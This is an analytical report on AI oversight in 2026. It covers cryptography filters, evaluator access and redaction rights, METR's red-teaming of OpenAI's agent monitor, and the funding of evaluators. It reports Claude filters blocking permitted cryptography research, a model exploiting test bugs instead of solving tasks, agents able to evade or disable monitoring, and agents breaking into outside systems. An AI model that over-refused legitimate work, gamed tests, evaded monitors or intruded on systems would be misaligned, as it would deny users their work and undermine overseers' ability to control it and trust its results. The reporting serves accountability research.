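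Academic researchers may feel the restrictions first. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, says colleagues have told him that AI models refused to help with ordinary research, sometimes with work the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. Over time, Grubbs expects some cryptographers to move to Europe and others to join AI companies, where more of their research would be secret. Large technology companies could probably negotiate exceptions, but start-ups and independent researchers could not. The reports of refusals are anecdotal, and the predictions come from someone whose own work is at stake.

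Anthropic expects its new filters to affect less than 0.006% (6 in 100,000) of sessions on its Opus models. That could still be a large share of cryptographers' sessions. If, hypothetically, cryptographers accounted for 10 in 100,000 sessions, the filters could interrupt more than half of those. Anthropic concedes that it may mistakenly block permitted work, including the design of new cryptography and research in number theory.

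The filters may also hinder the people who check AI findings. The review group used AI models to improve Anthropic's lattice attack and estimate the resources it would need. A reviewer who tried that with Claude after 8 December would apparently break the new policy, which covers improved attacks on widely used cryptography. The ban has no exception for customers in Anthropic's verification programme for security work. A tier for vetted cryptographers, with logs and limits like those for hazardous biological data, would do less damage than a ban on everyone.

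Fixing these weaknesses includes evaluating replacements and working out which systems are vulnerable, and a broad filter blocks some of that work just when engineers need it. Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, and none of this shows that every researcher needs the strongest attack tools.

### What a pause can buy

Mowshowitz supports letting the government decide and thinks a pause may be worthwhile if the consequences of a break are bad enough. Mowshowitz estimates that stopping the three leading companies would gain between a few months and a year or two. But defenders would not know exactly what would break, or when, so they would find it harder to prepare and to persuade others to prepare. Models would also keep improving, so discoveries would build up out of sight, and several systems might fail in quick succession once somebody resumed the work.

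The value of the extra time depends on what the encryption protects. Suppose an attack would arrive in 12 months and a pause delays it to 18. A website that needs 18 months to replace its signatures would have been open to forgery for six months, but the pause gives it time to finish. If a spy has already copied an encrypted medical record that must stay secret for ten years, the pause helps much less, because the spy can still read the record for eight and a half of those years instead of nine.

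A pause is therefore most useful for systems whose owners will finish migrating in the time it gains, which seem to include Anthropic's and OpenAI's. A pause does much less for stored secrets or for organisations that have not started migrating.

The vague public warning also has drawbacks. It confirmed to other states that AI can find weaknesses in deployed encryption, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms, and the later report about elliptic curves narrowed the search. It also leaves an engineer with a hundred systems to replace not knowing which to replace first. Once the most exposed users have had time to act, the government could help by naming the affected families of encryption while withholding the attacks. Only the companies and the government know the details needed to judge whether that would tell attackers more than they have already guessed.

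The arrangement the Financial Times described, in which small teams continue in cooperation with the NSA, would let defenders keep learning what was likely to fail, which a complete stop would not. Fewer people would also have access to the results. The results could still be stolen, and the arrangement would work only if the NSA had to pass warnings on. Goldwasser's distinction between disclosure and discovery also supports this approach. It makes sense to restrict who receives a practical attack on deployed systems, but much less sense to stop looking for one while capable rivals continue.

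### The dispute of 1977 to 1981

The NSA and academic cryptographers had a similar argument when the academic field was new. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee apparently acting on his own initiative, warned a professional body for engineers that publishing cryptography papers could violate controls on arms exports. Martin Hellman of Stanford University, who had helped invent public-key cryptography, was due to take part in a conference that October with two students. Hellman presented the students' papers for them on the advice of Stanford's lawyer, because the university could defend a tenured professor more easily than a student.

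In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, was trying to patent. Davida and the university protested, and the government lifted the order within about two months.

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then sought an agreement with the universities. The American Council on Education set up a Public Cryptography Study Group, which in February 1981 recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could request changes, an advisory committee could consider disagreements, and authors would remain free to publish. Davida, a member of the group, wrote a dissenting report that opposed even voluntary restraints.

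Voluntary review could keep a paper unpublished only if everyone who handled it cooperated. By 1989 Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, had designed new encryption methods at Xerox. The company sent his paper on them to the NSA, which objected to publication, and Xerox withheld it. John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, obtained a copy and posted it online.

The NSA has a better case now in one respect. In the 1970s it tried to limit research that gave the public stronger encryption, and a successful ban might have deprived online commerce of systems it later depended on. The reported proposals of 2026 are aimed at attacks. Altman's point about new algorithms shows that the two kinds of work overlap, but publishing a practical way to break deployed encryption is plainly more dangerous than publishing a new way to encrypt.

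The agency also has much more leverage than it did in 1981, when it needed the cooperation of researchers spread across many universities, who could work with pencil and paper. In 2026 a private request to three companies could apparently halt much of the leading AI research in the field. That makes a pause easier to arrange but removes some of the protection that academics had. The 1981 recommendations were public and left the final decision to authors. The NSA has shared its current proposals only with the companies, and nobody has reported any provision for appeals.

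A version of the 1981 system could still work for new attacks. Companies would show a finding to the government and to outside cryptographers, who would have a fixed time to recommend publication, delay or a warning without details. The review group spent two weeks on the lattice papers. Security clearances might make it harder to assemble such a panel, although they can also bring experts into secret work. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could lose the right to read their own research if it were classified.

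## What outside evaluators may see and publish

The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers could work mostly from the drafts, because a mathematical attack can be written out in full. Nobody can check a claim about a model's abilities from a paper alone. If a developer reports that its model can't help a novice make a weapon, an outsider who doubts the claim needs access to the model, preferably a version that doesn't refuse, and a record of how hard the developer tried to draw out the ability. The developer holds all of these and chooses which test results to release, and it earns nothing from a model it decides not to sell.

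Outside evaluators have to negotiate with the company they are testing over what they may see and publish. In 2026, companies expanded what evaluators could see much faster than what they could publish.

### Access to the model, to information and to time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluators' access to the model, to information about it, and to time. It assumes that evaluation teams stay the same size, so more time means more expert hours. It divides access to the model into three levels of depth.

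| Depth | What evaluators can do | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning shown or its refusals removed | Little about the design, though a dishonest evaluator could use a model without refusals to plan an attack |
| Grey-box | Also train the model on their own data and see the probability of each possible next word | Clues to the model's size and architecture, and tested ways around its safeguards |
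| White-box | Also inspect and change the model's internal activity | Enough to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights |

Grey-box access can save a lot of testing. Suppose a model picks the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read answers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. With grey-box access to the probability of each answer, the evaluator gets the 1-in-1,000 rate from a single attempt.

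White-box access matters most when a model may be hiding an ability. Steering internal activity recovered hidden abilities in models built to conceal them, but evaluators can only do this if they have access to a model's internals. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had used white-box methods on a closed model. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that in November OpenAI agreed to let researchers from Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, analyse its models from the inside. A developer can offer this access without sharing the weights by keeping them on its own servers or having the evaluators work in its offices.

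Information about the model helps evaluators decide what to test and how to read the results:

- **Training data.** Knowing which dangerous subjects the data covered suggests which abilities to look for. A full breakdown would also show competitors how the developer chose its data.
- **Deployment settings.** The standing instructions and tools a model receives can reveal whether it failed a dangerous task through inability or because its instructions forbade an answer.
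- **Internal test results.** Complete records can show that a low score came from weak testing. But they may also name particular pathogens or describe flaws in safeguards.
- **Safeguards.** Evaluators can aim their attacks better if they know how the filters work, and so could anyone who stole the description.

Each kind of information can be shared in more or less detail, sometimes only as a bare assurance. OpenAI once told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The assurance was useful, but METR had to take it on trust.

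Time is often the scarcest kind of access for outside evaluators. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that AI companies can sign to show they comply with European law, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. In a week, a team can run tests it already has, but it can't design new ones or repeat many that failed. A longer period can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the evaluators are testing a version nobody will use.

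These kinds of access can't fully replace one another. Charnock and colleagues point out that a hidden backdoor may be very hard to find from a model's answers, even with the whole training set, and that many documents are little use to a team with five days to read them. They combine the three kinds into three levels. Even the lowest, with black-box access and basic information, includes the 20 business days. They think companies could already offer the middle level, with grey-box access and more detailed information, because its security risks are manageable. They consider a leak unlikely, though an evaluator who works with several companies might accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

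### Evaluators inside the company

A company can show evaluators more on site than it would send them by email. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work on the developer's premises with access much like an employee's. METR (2026) reports that in a March 2026 pilot at Anthropic, one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. The researcher found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. None severely undermined the main claims in the risk report Anthropic had already published. METR noted that some of the vulnerabilities would have been very hard to find without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems, which a tester sending prompts from outside wouldn't have.

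In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days on site but needed six. Even then, they could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends a continuous presence instead, and compares it with inspection in older industries. At least two resident inspectors work at every American nuclear plant, and bank examiners are permanently based at the largest banks. Those inspectors have legal authority that AI evaluators lack, and METR was there only by invitation. A company that decides when to invite a reviewer can choose a time when it expects a good result.

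### Four levels of public reporting

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* assumes that the developer always receives the full findings, and sets out four options for what everyone else receives.

1. **No notice.** The public doesn't learn that a review took place. This protects sensitive material best but puts no outside pressure on the developer to fix anything.
2. **A statement that the review occurred.** Evaluators name the developer, the purpose and the dates. Readers may wrongly take the company's participation as a sign that it did well.
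3. **A summary report.** Evaluators add their main findings and recommendations, the access they had and the limits of their work, without setting out the evidence in detail.
4. **A detailed report.** Evaluators also explain their methods and evidence, so that readers can judge whether the conclusions follow. Such a report takes longer to clear, and a mistake could reveal more.

The paper recommends detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would then say which recommendations it accepts and how it will carry them out.

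Before publication, the developer would have a limited time to correct factual errors and ask for redactions. It could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed similar limits.

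This is a sensible rule, but it will be hard to apply to the findings that matter most. A report that a safeguard doesn't work is both unfavourable to the developer and security-sensitive. The developer has a good reason to withhold the details until it has fixed the safeguard, but it will still have an incentive to withhold them afterwards because they make it look bad. A temporary embargo, like those used for software bugs, would separate these motives better than a permanent redaction. The term "commercially sensitive" is a bigger problem, because a company could apply it to almost anything about how it trains a model. The paper does not name anyone to settle disputes about what counts as sensitive.

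It also discusses an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the review. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but a company would have most reason to use it when the findings were worst. The paper acknowledges this problem and concludes that developers should not be able to block publication.

### What developers publish about their own tests

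Reviews of this depth are still rare, so the public depends mostly on developers' own reports. These usually include scores on dangerous-capability tests, which can mislead without context. For example, a model that gets 40% on a virology test has beaten human experts if they average 30%, though 40% looks poor on its own. The score might also understate what the model can do if the developer gave it one attempt at each question and no tools.

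STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this problem, starting with chemical and biological tests. It includes a template for explaining what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected the developer's decisions. Charnock and colleagues cite the template as evidence that developers can describe their tests in more detail without creating a security risk. Most of what a reader needs, such as the number of questions or the human baseline, isn't hazardous. Readers also need to know whether the safeguards were switched on, because a model tested only with its safeguards on looks safer than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak.

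Companies' written safety policies are often vaguer than that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study that criticised one company's loose promise about information hazards, scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. They measure what companies have put in writing, so a company may be more or less careful than its score suggests.

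Legal duties have grown since then. Signatories of the EU code must have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about external evaluation, among other subjects. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to say how far outside evaluators took part. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they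 comply with the law.

### METR's review of OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI has an AI model that reviews what its internal agents do and flags suspicious behaviour for people to examine. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research tested this system, in an exercise separate from the Hugging Face investigation. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) says that they could see the company's internal code, the monitor's prompts and configuration, and internal documents, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) adds that they had an escort and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

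They estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that OpenAI intended to monitor between 75% and 94% of one main category of agent activity. For the part of that activity that came from OpenAI's internal coding agents, the estimate was 99.2%. They also found several ways an agent could have avoided or disabled the monitoring. More reassuringly, the monitor apparently returned errors on fewer than 0.2% of requests, and with minor exceptions it received the full record of what the agents had seen. These findings describe the system on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

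The findings exist in three versions. OpenAI's researchers and security staff received a 61-page report, the leaders of METR and Redwood got a 38-page version redacted by OpenAI, and the public got a short post. This is a form of tiered access in which, unusually, the evaluators' own organisations are in the middle tier.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR had agreed in advance to publish only a brief, general account in its public post, and that OpenAI could redact anything it considered confidential or sensitive "in its sole discretion". METR had no automatic right to describe what OpenAI removed, although it stands by each finding it published.

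As written, those terms would have let OpenAI remove nearly everything. To its credit, OpenAI didn't, even though the post was plainly embarrassing to the company. But readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed a worse finding, and the next company to sign such an agreement may be less restrained.

### Redaction rights compared

Other reviews in 2026 had different terms.

| Review | What the company could remove | What the evaluators could say about it |
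|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report on four developers, May | METR did not need approval, but some supporting context came out | They did not mark every omission |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI had to approve the whole post | They disclosed that approval was required |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the review | They explained how much the redactions mattered |
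| OpenAI's monitoring, October | Anything OpenAI judged confidential or sensitive | They had no automatic right to describe redactions |
| METR's study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, November | Any non-public information | They could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | They can explain how redactions affect their conclusions |

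The June test had the tightest terms, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Such approval rights evidently don't always keep out bad news, since METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same way. For example, the model exploited bugs in the tests instead of solving the tasks.

Even under better terms, a company can redact much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That may be true, but Anthropic also has a commercial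 interest in keeping the information from competitors.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they know how much they are taking on trust. The right to describe redactions may matter more than a promise to make few of them, because the promise is hard to check without that right.

OpenAI's latest agreements come closer to the rule in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. On 16 November it signed up Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce for a first round of embedded assessments. Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. It can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so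 and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The restriction on conversations has a fair purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or may mention something outside the review. But it also gives the company a say over some of the most valuable evidence, because staff often know about problems that nobody has written down.

Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but thinks the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. He thinks Goodfire's work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, looks more like a contract job than an independent review. Who pays evaluators also affects their independence, regardless of what their contracts allow them to publish.

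### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not say what information was involved.

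The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the reason given for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he was told nothing more specific. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. They also warned that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals was discouraging open disagreement about safety.

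The public evidence doesn't show who is right. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share information the company had good reason to protect, and a company can enforce a confidentiality rule selectively. OpenAI may also have legitimate reasons not to discuss the details of a personnel case.

The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. Interviews were a large part of METR's work at OpenAI, and an engineer who has seen a colleague lose a job over contact with METR will probably say less in the next interview. Companies could reduce that risk by telling employees in writing what they can discuss with an evaluator and whom to ask when they are unsure. Evaluators would need the same document so they could tell readers what staff were not free to discuss.

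### Whistleblower protection

California's law also protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks. A developer can't punish them for reporting its activities to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe those activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

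An outside evaluator such as METR is not on that list of recipients, so the law would probably not protect an employee who told METR more than the company allowed. Evaluators are not employees of the developer and depend largely on their contracts for protection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that these contracts should preserve any whistleblowing rights the evaluators have. It notes that a developer will want warning before anyone discloses its secrets, but that a long warning period could delay or discourage the disclosure.

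A protected way to report to an official is especially useful when the concern involves hazardous details. An employee who can turn only to the press must choose between staying silent and exposing something attackers could use. An official can receive the whole finding in confidence, provided the office has people who can understand it and somewhere safe to keep it.

### Safe harbours

Many people who test AI models have no contract with the developer. A graduate student who wants to find out whether a public chatbot will give dangerous advice has to ask it for that advice. To the company, this looks like misuse, and it may break the terms of service. The student could lose the account or, in the worst case, face a lawsuit.

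A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects outside evaluators when they act in good faith. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed both a legal safe harbour for AI, in which a company promises not to sue, and a technical one, which protects researchers from losing their accounts. The technical one probably matters more to most researchers, since a lawsuit is unlikely and a suspended account ends the project at once.

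The idea of protecting good-faith researchers from legal action comes from software security. In 2020 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommended that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and commit not to take legal action over it. AI companies have since extended protection mainly to people who join a bug bounty or sign an evaluation agreement, and usually only for specified kinds of testing. The law has changed less, and in October 2024 US copyright officials rejected a proposed exemption for researchers who bypass an AI model's technical restrictions to study its flaws.

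*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators who have a contract get a safe harbour clause in it, which would protect them as long as they used the agreed methods and stayed within the agreed scope. Without this protection, an evaluator worried about legal trouble might test less or soften the conclusions. The scope is hard to define because the most important discoveries are often ones nobody thought to include.

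### Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet reported that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken its bug bounty rules, but Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

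Both can be partly right. Cathedral found a real vulnerability, and Anthropic's customers are better off if the company fixes it. But good intentions don't make every step of a test acceptable. A tester can often prove that a vulnerability exists without reading the data it exposes, and the people whose salaries or contact details were exposed had not consented. A startup that sells security also benefits from a dramatic result, and Anthropic benefits from playing it down.

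Anthropic can promise not to sue over tests of its own systems, but when a test goes through a supplier's software, Anthropic can't waive the supplier's rights or stop a prosecutor. A safe harbour that covers only the target's own systems doesn't protect tests of a route that real attackers can use. Closing that gap would take agreements with the main suppliers, or a law.

AI agents also make the limits of a test harder to enforce. A human tester who comes across a salary file can stop and think before opening it, but agents that get through a company's systems in hours may have opened it before anyone looks. Rules for this kind of testing would need to specify beforehand which systems and data the agents must not touch, and require technical blocks to stop them and a complete log that both sides can examine afterwards. If the company and the tester disagreed about what happened, the log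 would be better evidence than their own accounts.

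## Who pays for this research and who staffs it

Even an evaluator with excellent access to a model needs money and skilled people to use that access. A researcher can run an existing set of questions on a model in an afternoon, but the answers are weak evidence of what a person could do with the model's help. Measuring that takes volunteers, a place for them to work and months of effort.

### What a serious test needs

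In the summer of 2025 the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI models help beginners with hazardous laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together stood in for the work of making a virus. Half the participants could use only the internet, while the others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

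Five of the 76 beginners who had only the internet completed the three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 who had AI models. Without the internet-only control group, readers might have taken the four successes as proof that the models had helped.

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped lead it. That is about $12,400 per participant. METR estimates that a leading set of virology questions cost $0.4 million to build and a broader biology set cost $2.9 million. Developers can reuse a question set on every new model, but most sets lose much of their value within months, once models outscore experts.

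A test on this scale has several ingredients:

- **Subject experts** design realistic tasks and judge the results. Active Site's assessors did not know which group a sample came from.
- **Engineers** set up the models, tools and records. The think tank IFP estimates that each technical employee costs the US government about $350,000 a year, including overheads.
- **Computing** takes a modest share when evaluators test models without training them. IFP's costing of a national testing centre implies about 7% of the budget.
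- **Secure systems** stop questions from leaking and control groups from cheating. Active Site handed out its own laptops and blocked AI tools on the network.
- **Human participants** need pay, safety training and an ethics board's approval.

METR thinks a shortage of people, above all good operations staff, was a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year.

Even so, the trial was too small. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance would have required about 630 participants, by a standard approximation. At the same cost per participant, a trial of that size would cost nearly $8 million, though METR says most of the costs are fixed, so the real figure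 would probably be lower.

Such trials are also slow. Four new frontier models came out while this one was running, and companies often release a model only days or a few weeks after finishing it. METR therefore suggests running such trials twice a year, as a check on the quick tests companies use before each release. At the 2025 price, that would cost $3.8 million a year, about a quarter of the 2026 budget of the US government's testing centre.

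### Budgets and headcounts

That centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. IFP puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a $10 million loan. Spent entirely on technical staff at $350,000 each, that would pay for at most 43 people. IFP thinks CAISI needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of the tasks the White House has given it and $84 million to do all of them. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, says it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the government's request to Congress for 2027 as $28 million.

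Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had about six times as much funding. DSIT, the ministry that runs it, gave it £66 million for 2025–26 and planned £60 million a year after that, a cut even before inflation. The government pledged more in October 2026, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had been involved in security incidents during testing. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an extra £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a new AI biosecurity laboratory.

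The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that AISI lacks, but a smaller technical team. Its safety unit has over 40 people, according to a parliamentary reply reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office contracts out much of its testing. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) values the tender at €9 million, split into six lots. The nonprofit FAR.AI and its partners won the three-year lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026). An average lot is worth €1.5 million, slightly less than the Active Site trial cost. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice lists human trials among the services the Commission may request, but a contract of that size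 could hardly pay for a large trial.

Private money comes mainly from philanthropists and AI companies. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a leading philanthropic funder of AI safety. The companies have also set up a joint fund, described in *AI Safety Fund* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Body | Money | People | Figures from |
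|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60M a year from 2026–27, plus £120M announced in October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff in 2026 | DSIT, Hürriyet Daily News |
| US CAISI | About $15M in 2026, $28M requested for 2027 | No headcount in the budget papers | IFP, Gates and Szakal |
| EU AI Office | €9M tender for outside testing, 2025 | More than 140 in 2026, over 40 of them in the safety unit | MLex, Pisonero Hernández |
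| Coefficient Giving | Call for about $40M of technical AI safety research, February 2025 | Funds other groups | Its own announcement |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10M since 2023 | Funds other groups | Frontier Model Forum |
| AI companies' own teams | No comparable public total | No comparable public total | – |
| METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio | Mostly grants and contracts for particular projects | Apollo has assigned six people to OpenAI for four months | Apollo's 2026 agreement |

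The nonprofits depend on several of these funders. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo and SecureBio among 11 groups that shared just over $5 million in December 2025, chosen from more than 100 proposals. SecureBio is also part of the European consortium and had an earlier contract from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). Having several funders makes a nonprofit less dependent on any one of them, but short projects make it hard to offer permanent jobs.

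### Why the posts are hard to fill

AI companies pay far more than the bodies that test them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the AI Office was offering $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax to pay, while technical staff at leading companies could easily earn seven-figure packages. The AI Security Institute tops up civil service salaries with a special allowance, but most offers for one of its technical posts fell between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its advertisement. The ministry advertised the job of running the institute at £100,000.

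This research is hard to staff as well as to fund, because few people understand both frontier AI and a hazardous field. In *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the European Commission asks for specialists who combine the two, in subjects such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. They must be EU citizens who know two official EU languages, and their first contract lasts one year. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that very few AI experts have European nationality. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime. At least two members of the AI Office left for AISI in 2025.

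The Commission expects to fill about 40 contract posts in 2027, if the budget allows. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units concerned currently have 71 staff. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 that they needed at least 200. Even if the Commission fills every new post and nobody leaves, the units will have little more than half that number.

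The AI Security Institute (AISI) recruits more easily because it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and has special permission to depart from normal civil service hiring. The Civil Service Commission, the regulator, describes this in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Security vetting requirements take longer to meet. AISI tells applicants that standard clearance usually requires at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest level at least ten. Not every role needs clearance, but a biologist who has just arrived from abroad may have to wait years to see the material on which their advice would be most useful.

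Many of AISI's staff used to work for the companies it tests, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. Such staff know how these companies build models and where to look for problems, which is hard to learn from outside, but they may also trust former colleagues too readily.

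A government tester who hopes for a job at an AI company at several times the salary has a reason to avoid offending the company, and one who takes the job brings knowledge of the private test questions. There seem to be no public figures on how often testers make this move, so this is more a plausible conflict of interest than a documented one. A waiting period before testers could join a company they had tested would help, but it would make government jobs even less attractive. Governments could also publish the number of such moves at almost no cost.

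### The deadline for outside auditors

In December 2026 the White House added to the demand for these people. On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that by the end of the month they would form internal safety teams and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

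Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no set date to finish. A company can therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with them.

If each of the six companies wanted a team as large as Apollo's at OpenAI, they would need 36 people in total, nearly as many as work in the AI Office's safety unit. At IFP's rate, these staff would cost about $12.6 million a year, which the companies can easily afford. Finding them would be harder, because METR and Apollo already have commitments at OpenAI and the yearly audits under Illinois's law will also need people. Companies that need staff quickly may recruit from government institutes, which cannot match the companies' pay.

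Accounting and security firms could fill some of the gap. Their auditors could check whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept records and acted on the results, since this work requires care more than expertise in virology. Specialists would still have to judge whether the tests were any good. A contract that left out that judgment could be staffed by January, but readers of the audit would need to know that nobody had assessed the quality of the tests.

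### How the source of money can affect the findings

| Who pays | How it can bias the work | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer being tested | Evaluators who want to be hired again may soften findings or accept a narrow scope | Somebody else picks the evaluator, a fixed fee in advance, published terms |
| A pooled industry fund | Members may avoid subjects that would embarrass all of them | An outside administrator, open calls for proposals, independent reviewers |
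| Philanthropy | Donors' own theories of risk shape the research, and some own shares in AI companies | Several donors, disclosure of investments, grants that last for years |
| A levy on developers | Companies may lobby over the rate or what the money can buy | A law that fixes the rate, and a public body that spends the money |
| General taxation | Ministers may cut budgets or suppress awkward results | Budgets set years ahead, a duty to publish, scrutiny by legislators |

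The best evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from another industry. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone. But it suggests that the six companies' auditors would be more reliable if someone else chose and paid them.

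METR's policy in 2025 was to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free model access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious pressure, but the company being evaluated still decides whether to invite METR back.

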